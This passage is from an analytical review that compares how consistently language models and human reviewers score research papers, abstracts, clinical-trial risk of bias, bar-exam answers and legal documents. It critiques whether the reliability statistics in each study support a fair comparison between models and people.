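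The choice of manuscripts put the models at a disadvantage, so this result is weaker evidence against them than it appears. The 120 manuscripts were 40 well-regarded published papers, each in three versions: the original, one with an added scientific flaw and one with an added logical flaw. People gave the flawed versions clearly lower scores, while the models scored them about the same as the originals. The models therefore rated all 120 manuscripts as similar in quality, and an ICC is low on such a set even when repeated scores hardly differ. Missing the flaws is a serious weakness, but it is mainly a problem of validity rather than reliability. It is also unclear what the human figure measures, because each of the 24 doctoral candidates read ten different papers, which gives two readers per manuscript but no second reading by the same person.

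### Different models against different people

Conference abstracts are a closer match to ordinary reviewing. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) used 160 abstracts from a research retreat at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio. Two reviewers, randomly assigned from a group of fourteen senior researchers, scored each abstract. ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored all 160 with the same rubric, which had seven criteria on a five-point scale.

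The published ICCs for the criteria and the overall average ranged from 0.59 to 0.87 for the models and from 0.15 to 0.55 for people. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because the model ICCs describe the average of three models and the human ICCs describe the average of two people. The table converts both to the same number of raters.

| | One rater | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.32–0.69 | 0.59–0.87 |
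| People | 0.08–0.38 | 0.21–0.65 |

The gap narrows, but the models still agree much more closely. Both ICCs treat differences in how harshly reviewers score as error, so the choice of coefficient doesn't explain the result either. Among the studies on research documents, this one provides the best evidence that different models can agree more than different people do.

Differences in reviewing conditions may explain some of that lead. The human reviewers often worked outside their own fields, and each scored between 1 and 28 abstracts, so some had little chance to settle on a standard. The models received the abstracts ten at a time so they could compare them. Liu and colleagues found no effect of an abstract's position within the batch, and changing which abstracts appeared together made little difference to average scores.

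The models agreed with each other about the impact of the research more than they agreed with human reviewers. The average of the three models had an ICC of 0.76, but the ICCs between the models and the human reviewers were only 0.31 for Claude, 0.27 for ChatGPT and 0.04 for Gemini. Human scores for such subjective criteria were unreliable, which limits how closely any other scores could match them. However, we would also expect this pattern if the models shared an idea of impact that people don't hold.

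Liu and colleagues argue that adding a model's score to the human ones will improve reliability, citing the Spearman-Brown formula, which assumes that the new rater measures the same thing as the others. The ICCs between people and a model seem to describe a panel of two people plus that model, since the study's power calculation uses three raters. If so, panels with Gemini had an ICC of 0.04 for impact and 0.06 for general applicability, both lower than the ICC for two people alone on any criterion. Gemini's leniency may be part of the problem. Its overall scores averaged 0.42 points higher than people's, and an adjustment could correct for that.

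The models' advantage is less clear with full papers. In Leysen and colleagues' experiment on ICLR submissions, rank correlations between pairs of different models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Agreement between human ICLR reviewers falls inside that range, so whether different models agree more than different people do depends on which models a conference would use.

### Adding a model to a human panel

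The human figure for ICLR comes from *PRAIB*, a benchmark by Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) of 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the human ratings and for five models' ratings against the human panels. One of the five, OpenReviewer, is a small model trained specifically to write reviews.

| Reviewers | Alpha, ICLR | Alpha, NeurIPS |
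|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| With GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| With OpenReviewer | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| With Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| With Gemma 3 12B | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| With DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Each model seems to have joined the panel as an extra reviewer, since the results are compared with a human-only baseline. If so, the table understates the differences between models, because most of the agreement it measures is between people. In a panel of four people and one model, only four of the ten pairs of reviewers include the model. The ICLR alpha rises from 0.34 to 0.36 with GPT-5, which would require an alpha of roughly 0.39 in the pairs that include it. With DeepSeek the alpha falls to 0.14, which would require about −0.16 in its pairs. These estimates ignore the change in chance disagreement when a model joins.

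Alpha counts leniency as disagreement, and the models in this study tended to rate papers too highly, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek rated the worse papers higher. Correcting the models' average scores might recover some of the lost agreement.

GPT-5's small advantage is harder to interpret because the model dates from August 2025, and its training data may include some of ICLR's public reviews and decisions. To limit this risk, Żurawicki and colleagues used only papers from 2025 in a separate analysis of the reviews' criticisms, but the alphas cover all five years.

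Żurawicki and colleagues also compared each model's ratings under two prompts. GPT-5 had an alpha of 0.76 on ICLR papers and 0.47 on NeurIPS papers, while the other four models were near zero or below. GPT-5's 0.76 measures one model's agreement with itself, while the human 0.34 measures agreement between different people, so the two figures don't show that GPT-5 is more consistent than people. Żurawicki and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt influenced the other models' scores more than the papers did. That may be right, but a model would also have an alpha near zero if it gave nearly every paper the same rating or became much harsher under the second prompt. They didn't rerun the models with the same prompt, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

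Jiang and Ng make a similar comparison in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)* for a reviewing system that they offer to authors. The system's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with those of a human reviewer, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. The comparison is fair for judging whether the system could take one reviewer's place, because both correlations use a single human reviewer as the reference and only the other reviewer changes. Guo's test of models against a third reviewer follows the same logic.

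A system's scores can correlate with a person's as well as another person's do, even if the system judges papers differently. If a model has less random error than a person and measures the same qualities, its correlation should be higher. With a human reliability of 0.41 and an assumed rerun reliability of 0.85 for the system, its correlation with one person could reach √(0.85 × 0.41), or 0.59. The observed 0.42 implies a correlation of about 0.71 between the system's average score over many reruns and the view that human reviewers share. The system could therefore be more consistent than a person but further from the consensus, and these differences could offset each other in the observed correlation.

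### Narrow scores and unequal panels

Liu and colleagues call the models' scoring more consistent, partly because the models' scores had a narrower spread than those of many human reviewers, but a narrow spread is not evidence of reliability.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues had three models review the original versions of 50 ICLR 2026 submissions (*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, 2026).

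| Reviewer | Average score | Standard deviation | Correlation with average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 1.9 | |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 0.8 | −0.01 |

All three models' scores were less spread out than people's, but only GPT-5's were clearly related to the human scores. Llama gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected papers 8.03, so its scores carried almost no information about the decisions.

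GPT-5's correlation of 0.62 is higher than the roughly 0.46 expected between one additional person and the average of a typical panel, based on the reliability that Huang and Zhou estimated for ICLR reviewers. The difference could be due to chance, because with only 50 papers, the 95 percent interval for GPT-5 runs from about 0.41 to 0.77.

Comparisons can also be unfair to models. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* covers 300 ICLR 2026 papers, split equally among rejected papers, accepted posters and the more selective oral presentations. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished posters from orals. Human reviewers did, with median ratings of 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for orals.

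However, the human rating of each paper was an average over several reviewers, while each model reviewed the paper once. An average is more reliable than a single rating and can take values between the steps of the rating scale. The people who chose the oral presentations could also see the human ratings. The experimenters could have made the comparison fairer by testing whether one person's rating separated the two groups, or by averaging the three models' ratings, but the human ratings would still have influenced the decisions.

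### The comparisons side by side

None of these studies had several people and several models each rate the same full papers twice, which would have allowed every fair comparison in one study. The table shows what each study compared. Figures are correlations, ICCs or alphas unless marked as percentages, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Model figure | Human figure | Type of comparison | Fair? |
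|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the top quarter of papers, same model or company | Less disagreement than people | 23.0–25.9% disagreement | Reruns or related models against different committees | No |
| Selecting the top quarter of papers, different companies | From less disagreement than people to worse than chance | 23.0–25.9% disagreement | Different models against different committees | Partly; each model rating pools about 15 comparisons |
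| Weighting the sections of a paper | 0.952 | 0.891 | One model repeated against people repeated | Yes, unless the model's answers are averages of five |
| Scoring humanities and social-science papers | Below 0.75 | 0.75 or more | One model repeated against an unclear human repeat | Doubtful |
| Scoring conference abstracts | 0.32–0.69 | 0.08–0.38 | Different models against different people, one rater each | Mostly |
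| Rating ICLR papers, pairs of models | 0.15–0.66 | 0.34 | Different models against different people | Partly; the papers and coefficients differ |
| Rating ICLR papers, GPT-5 with two prompts | 0.76 | 0.34 | One model with itself against different people | No |
| Rating ICLR papers, GPT-5 added to the panel | 0.36 | 0.34 | Human panel with and without the model | Yes, for agreement with people |
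| Scoring papers with Jiang and Ng's system | 0.42 | 0.41 | Model and person against two people | Yes, for agreement with people |

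## Models and people compared on trials, exams and legal documents

Conference reviewers decide for themselves how to weigh a paper's strengths and weaknesses, but reviewers of other documents often have fixed criteria. An assessor of a clinical trial answers set questions about how the investigators ran it, an exam marker has a rubric and a model answer, and a lawyer sorts documents by whether they are relevant to a written request. Fixed criteria help people and models review more consistently. They help a lot when a reviewer can settle them by finding a fact in the document, and much less when they need interpretation.

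### How people assess risk of bias

A systematic review combines the results of the trials on a medical question. Reviewers also assess each trial's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting distorted the result. The most widely used tools for this assessment come from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews.

Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) describe the current tool, RoB 2, in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*. Its five domains cover random assignment of patients, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, outcome measurement and selective reporting of results. In each domain, reviewers answer signalling questions, and a decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. A trial is at low risk overall only if it is at low risk in all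 five domains.

Even experienced reviewers often disagree. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites a study by Minozzi and colleagues that found a kappa of 0.16 for the overall risk-of-bias verdict and 0.04 to 0.45 for the individual domains. The two NeurIPS committees reached a kappa of about 0.33 without a decision tree, although each of their decisions drew on several reviews.

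Reviewers may agree less on overall verdicts than on domain verdicts partly because a single disputed domain can change the overall verdict. Suppose a trial deserves a low-risk verdict in every domain, and each reviewer independently marks each domain down to "some concerns" 10 percent of the time. Two reviewers would agree on 82 percent of the domain verdicts but only 52 percent of the overall verdicts. The effect is weaker for trials with an obvious serious flaw, since one high-risk domain makes the whole trial high risk regardless of how the reviewers judge the others.

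Agreement also varies greatly between domains. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compares the ratings that different reviews gave the same physical therapy trials using the older tool, RoB 1, in which reviewers rate seven domains as low, unclear or high risk. Kappa was 0.82 for allocation concealment (whether the staff enrolling patients could foresee the next treatment assignment) and −0.04 for the blinding of participants. Trial reports usually state how the investigators concealed the assignments, but patients who do exercises know they are doing them, so reviewers have to decide how much the lack of blinding matters.

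In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, the kappa for the overall risk of bias rating on 108 trials was only 0.02. For 45 of these trials, the Cochrane reviewers chose "high" and the outside reviewers chose "unclear". Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to treat incomplete reporting.

More detailed rules might reduce such disagreements. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, a study protocol, suggests that intensive training and decision rules set in advance explain the unusually high agreement in its authors' earlier work. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, cite a study of RoB 2 in which reviewers received a document on how to apply the tool. Kappa for the overall verdict then rose from −0.15 to 0.42 for the last 11 trials, though the practice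 reviewers had gained by then may explain some of the improvement.

### Models on the same task

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 in a preregistered study, *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*. The models assessed 100 trials with each tool, and the researchers compared the results with published human judgements. A second researcher then repeated every assessment in a new session.

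Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT o3 one trial from each of 50 reviews (*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*). They compared its ratings with those of the review authors and those of their own panel of three people, who had not seen the review authors' ratings.

In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o assess 75 trials twice from the methods text alone. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) also ran their model twice, on 29 trials. Vidor and colleagues used ROBUST-RCT on nine trials. This newer, simpler tool has six items and four levels of risk.

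| Study and tool | Trials | Model | Agreement with people | Agreement with itself | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues, RoB 1 | 100 | Four models | 0.27–0.39 | 0.47–0.71 | Not measured |
| Nyrhi and colleagues, RoB 2 | 100 | Four models | 0.06–0.13 | 0.34–0.52 | Not measured |
| Gandhi and colleagues, RoB 2 | 50 | ChatGPT o3 | 0.14 (authors), 0.23 (panel) | Not measured | 0.36 (authors and panel), 0.56 (within panel) |
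| Rose and colleagues, RoB 1 | 75 | GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.62 | Not measured |
| Lai and colleagues, RoB 2 domains | 29 | o3-mini-high | 0.23–0.47 | 0.39–0.86 | Not measured |
| Vidor and colleagues, ROBUST-RCT | 9 | Four models | 0.46–0.69 (AC2) | Not measured | 0.49 |

The figures are kappas, except for Vidor and colleagues' AC2. For Lai and colleagues' study, agreement with people is calculated from the published counts and averaged over the two runs. All of these models are well behind current ones.

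The models agreed with themselves more than with people in every study that measured both. The difference is clearest in Lai and colleagues' study, which reduced each verdict to "low risk" or "not low risk".

| Domain | Identical in both runs | Kappa between runs | Kappa with Cochrane authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 93% | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Departures from planned treatment | 79% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
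| Missing data | 83% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Measurement of outcome | 97% | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Selective reporting | 93% | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The model was most consistent on random assignment, where it agreed least with the Cochrane authors. Lai and colleagues describe its average accuracy of 74.5 percent as moderate, but a reviewer who called every domain low risk would have scored 78.6 percent and had perfect test-retest reliability.

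Rose and colleagues compare GPT-4o's 74.7 percent agreement with itself to the highest estimates of agreement between people, which is again an unfair comparison of test-retest with inter-rater reliability. They also put human agreement in earlier studies at 16 to 81 percent. The 16 percent figure is probably Minozzi's kappa of 0.16 misread as a percentage, because two reviewers who used three categories at the same rates as each other would agree on at least a third of trials by chance.

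### Can a model replace one of the human assessors?

Nyrhi and colleagues suggest that the models agree with people on RoB 2 about as poorly as trained human reviewers agree with each other, with kappas they put at 0.15 to 0.20 for the humans. All four models' confidence intervals overlap that range, but the human figures come from other trials. Gandhi and colleagues provide a better test because they compared both o3 and the review authors with the same panel.

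| Domain | Review authors and panel | o3 and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Departures from planned treatment | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Missing data | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Measurement of outcome | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Selective reporting | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Overall verdict | 0.36 | 0.23 |

On three of the five domains, o3 agreed with the panel more closely than the review authors did. It agreed less closely on the overall verdict, but the 95 percent intervals (0.15 to 0.55 for the review authors and 0.00 to 0.43 for o3) overlap too much to tell which was closer. The panel members' agreement with one another, 0.56, is a less suitable baseline because they belonged to one research team and may have shared an approach to the tool.

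The panel also looked up trial registrations, while o3 was prompted to judge only what the article reported. Gandhi and colleagues think this instruction made the model stricter. It rated 17 trials high risk and 12 low risk, compared with 6 and 28 for the review authors. Given these totals, o3 and the review authors could have agreed on at most 34 of the 50 trials, for an unweighted kappa of 0.54. They agreed on 18, for a kappa of 0.07, so strictness explains only part of the disagreement. Nyrhi and colleagues found a similar unweighted kappa, 0.06, for o3 on different trials.

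Missing trial protocols don't seem to explain the low agreement either. When Nyrhi and colleagues filled in the human verdict on selective reporting for trials without a protocol, o3's overall kappa was 0.05.

Models are sometimes more lenient than human reviewers. GPT-4o rated 24 of Rose and colleagues' 75 trials low risk, twice as many as the Cochrane authors did, perhaps because problems such as missing data often appear only in the results section.

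The ROBUST-RCT results look better, but they are hard to compare with the others. Vidor and colleagues used AC2, which gives partial credit, for the models but an unweighted kappa for people. The published percentages also don't reproduce the coefficients. For GPT-4-turbo, an observed agreement of 84 percent and an expected agreement of 35 percent would give an AC2 of 0.75, not the published 0.60.

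Agreement pooled across all six items can also be perfect even when reviewers don't distinguish one trial from another. Two reviewers who rated the same three items low risk and the other three high risk in every trial would agree on all 54 judgements.

None of these studies compares both models with each other and people with each other on the same trials. Nyrhi and colleagues tested four models on the same trials, but they compared each model only with people and with its own second run.

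### The Thai bar exam

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council with three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. All six scored the same 15 exam answers from 0 to 10, using the same question, grading regulations, reference answer and candidate's answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the models.

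Most of the difference came from three answers to a question about the authority of company directors. The candidates reached the right conclusion but did not name the section of the law that the answer key treats as decisive. The regulations give a correct conclusion 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but do not specify how serious this omission is. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. The language models gave them between 5.5 and 7.

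Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. With all 15 answers but without the strict examiner, alpha for the other two examiners was 0.76. The models' apparent advantage therefore depends almost entirely on how one examiner marked three answers.

Removing the contested answers also favours the examiners, because dropping the items people disagreed on most would raise their alpha in almost any dataset. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had good reason to single these answers out, since the regulations do have a gap, but a stronger test would identify such gaps before anyone marks the answers.

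The sample of 15 answers illustrates how an ambiguous rule divides markers, but it is too small to establish how much more consistent models are in general. The 95 percent interval for alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the models. The interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.76, barely excludes zero. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the answers as independent even though five candidates wrote three each. One candidate, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the judging models and so marked its own answers.

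There are also few examiners and models. If one of three examiners takes the strict view, the share of all examiners who would take it could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. The choice of models also matters. Akarajaradwong and colleagues extended the test to 26 models, of which 22 scored the contested answers roughly as the two lenient examiners did. Those 22 had an alpha of only 0.56 across all 15 answers.

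No model consistently took the strict examiner's view. If many examiners share that view, replacing them with models would remove a legitimate interpretation of the regulations without anyone deciding to reject it. Choosing a model for its agreement with the average examiner makes this more likely, because a strict model would look inaccurate.

The three main models scored the answers three more times at temperature zero. Each model's alpha across these runs was between 0.88 and 1.00, higher than the alpha of 0.77 between models. The examiners marked each answer only once, so there is no comparable figure for them.

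### Relevance in legal document review

In US litigation, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, so lawyers may have to sort millions of emails and files by relevance. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) studied a review that 225 lawyers had carried out for a government investigation of Verizon's purchase of MCI. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each re-sorted a random sample of 5,000 of the documents without seeing the original decisions.

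| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original review and team A | 75.6% | 0.16 |
| Original review and team B | 72.0% | 0.15 |
| Team A and team B | 70.3% | 0.24 |

The first two kappas are calculated from the published counts. Between them, the two teams marked 2,067 documents as relevant, but they agreed on only 580 of those. The original lawyers had marked 9.8 percent of the sample as relevant, so a reviewer who rejected every document would have agreed with them 90 percent of the time, more often than either team did.

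Some of the disagreement arises because some reviewers are stricter than others, as with assessors of trials. Team A marked 24 percent of documents as relevant and team B 29 percent. Roitblat and colleagues point out that lawyers may define relevance more broadly or narrowly depending on the opponent and the risks of disclosure. Reviewers also get tired, and the original lawyers had worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months.

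Barnett and Godjevac (2011) also found low agreement, among seven groups of reviewers. There is less evidence on whether a lawyer makes the same decisions twice. The e-Discovery Team's *A Modest Contribution to the Science of Search* (2013) describes one employment lawyer who searched the same 699,082 Enron emails and attachments twice for documents about dismissals. The lawyer used software to help classify the documents, so any inconsistency reflects the software as well as the person.

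Roitblat and colleagues also tested two commercial classification systems, which predate language models. Both agreed with the original review on about 83 to 84 percent of documents, with kappas of 0.25 and 0.29. They came closer to the original review than either human team did, and this comparison is a fair test of whether software could replace a second team. Part of their advantage probably comes from a stricter threshold, because they marked only 16 to 17 percent of documents as relevant.

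No 2025 or 2026 study has been found that runs a language model repeatedly on the same relevance decisions. The closest tests don't measure repeatability. *Beyond the Bar* describes an earlier use of GPT-4 in a live legal matter, where the model received the written instructions that lawyers normally give human reviewers. According to ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-Document Responsiveness Test, Model Price Did Not Predict Accuracy*, the legal services company Percipient gave ten model variants a 78-document review task, and nine of them scored within eight points of one another. Similar total scores don't show that the models chose the same documents, or that any of them would choose the same documents if run again.

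An article in the National Law Review reports that AI systems answered simple legal queries much more consistently than complex ones. The same might be true of relevance review, where each document needs only a yes or no, but that answer can still depend on a difficult interpretation of the request.

### The effect of categories and base rates

These tasks are hard to compare directly because they differ in the number of categories and the share of documents in each. Two of the comparisons below come from the legal track of TREC, a US government-sponsored series of search experiments that Roitblat and colleagues discuss. In both, a second assessor judged a sample in which the first assessor had marked half the documents as relevant.

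| Comparison | Categories | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Cochrane authors, overall risk | 3 | 50.7% | 37.1% | 0.22 |
| The same, with unclear and high merged | 2 | 70.7% | 62.2% | 0.22 |
| The same, with low and unclear merged | 2 | 64.0% | 45.9% | 0.34 |
| Two legal teams, random sample | 2 | 70.3% | 61.0% | 0.24 |
| TREC assessors, 2008 and earlier years | 2 | 71.3% | 50% | 0.43 |
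| TREC assessors, 2006 | 2 | 76% | 50% | 0.52 |

Merging "unclear" and "high" raises GPT-4o's agreement with people by 20 percentage points, to 70.7 percent, but does not noticeably improve its kappa. Rose and colleagues compare the 70.7 percent with the highest human figures, but most of the increase comes from having fewer ways to disagree. Merging "low" and "unclear" raises agreement less but kappa more, because GPT-4o was better at recognising the trials that people considered high risk than at telling "low" from "unclear".

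The two legal teams and the 2008 TREC assessors had almost the same percent agreement but very different kappas. The TREC assessors accepted 58 percent of the documents that earlier assessors had marked relevant and 18 percent of the others. At these rates, in a collection where 10 percent of documents were relevant, their agreement would have risen to about 80 percent and their kappa would have fallen to 0.26. The balanced sample could therefore explain nearly all of their apparent advantage in kappa over the legal teams.

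Agreement scores also depend on the coefficient used. Giving partial credit for near misses raises the kappa between o3 and Gandhi and colleagues' panel from 0.17 to 0.23. In Nyrhi and colleagues' RoB 2 test, Gemini Flash 2.0 had by far the highest AC2, at 0.45, even though it identified only 5 percent of the high-risk trials.

### Do fixed criteria improve consistency?

Because of these differences, comparisons within one task are better evidence about fixed criteria than comparisons between tasks. GPT-4o's kappa with Cochrane authors was 0.54 for randomisation, which RoB 1 defines fairly concretely, but 0.22 for the overall verdict. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, the two groups of people also agreed most closely on the random assignment domain, as did o3 and the panel. In Lai and colleagues' study, however, the model agreed least with people on that domain.

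In the bar-exam study, alpha among the three main models fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the grading regulations, and to 0.47 without the model answer. The examiners always had both, so the experiment can't show whether these materials improve agreement more among models than among people. In the Chinese exam study discussed earlier, trained people agreed more closely than models did on the same essays, so a shared rubric doesn't always favour models.

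Fixed criteria can also leave the hardest decision open. In the bar exam, everyone could see that the decisive section was missing, but the regulations did not specify the penalty. A rule specifying it would probably raise agreement among examiners and models. But agreement would rise whether the rule required 1 point or 7, so higher agreement would not be evidence that the penalty was fair.
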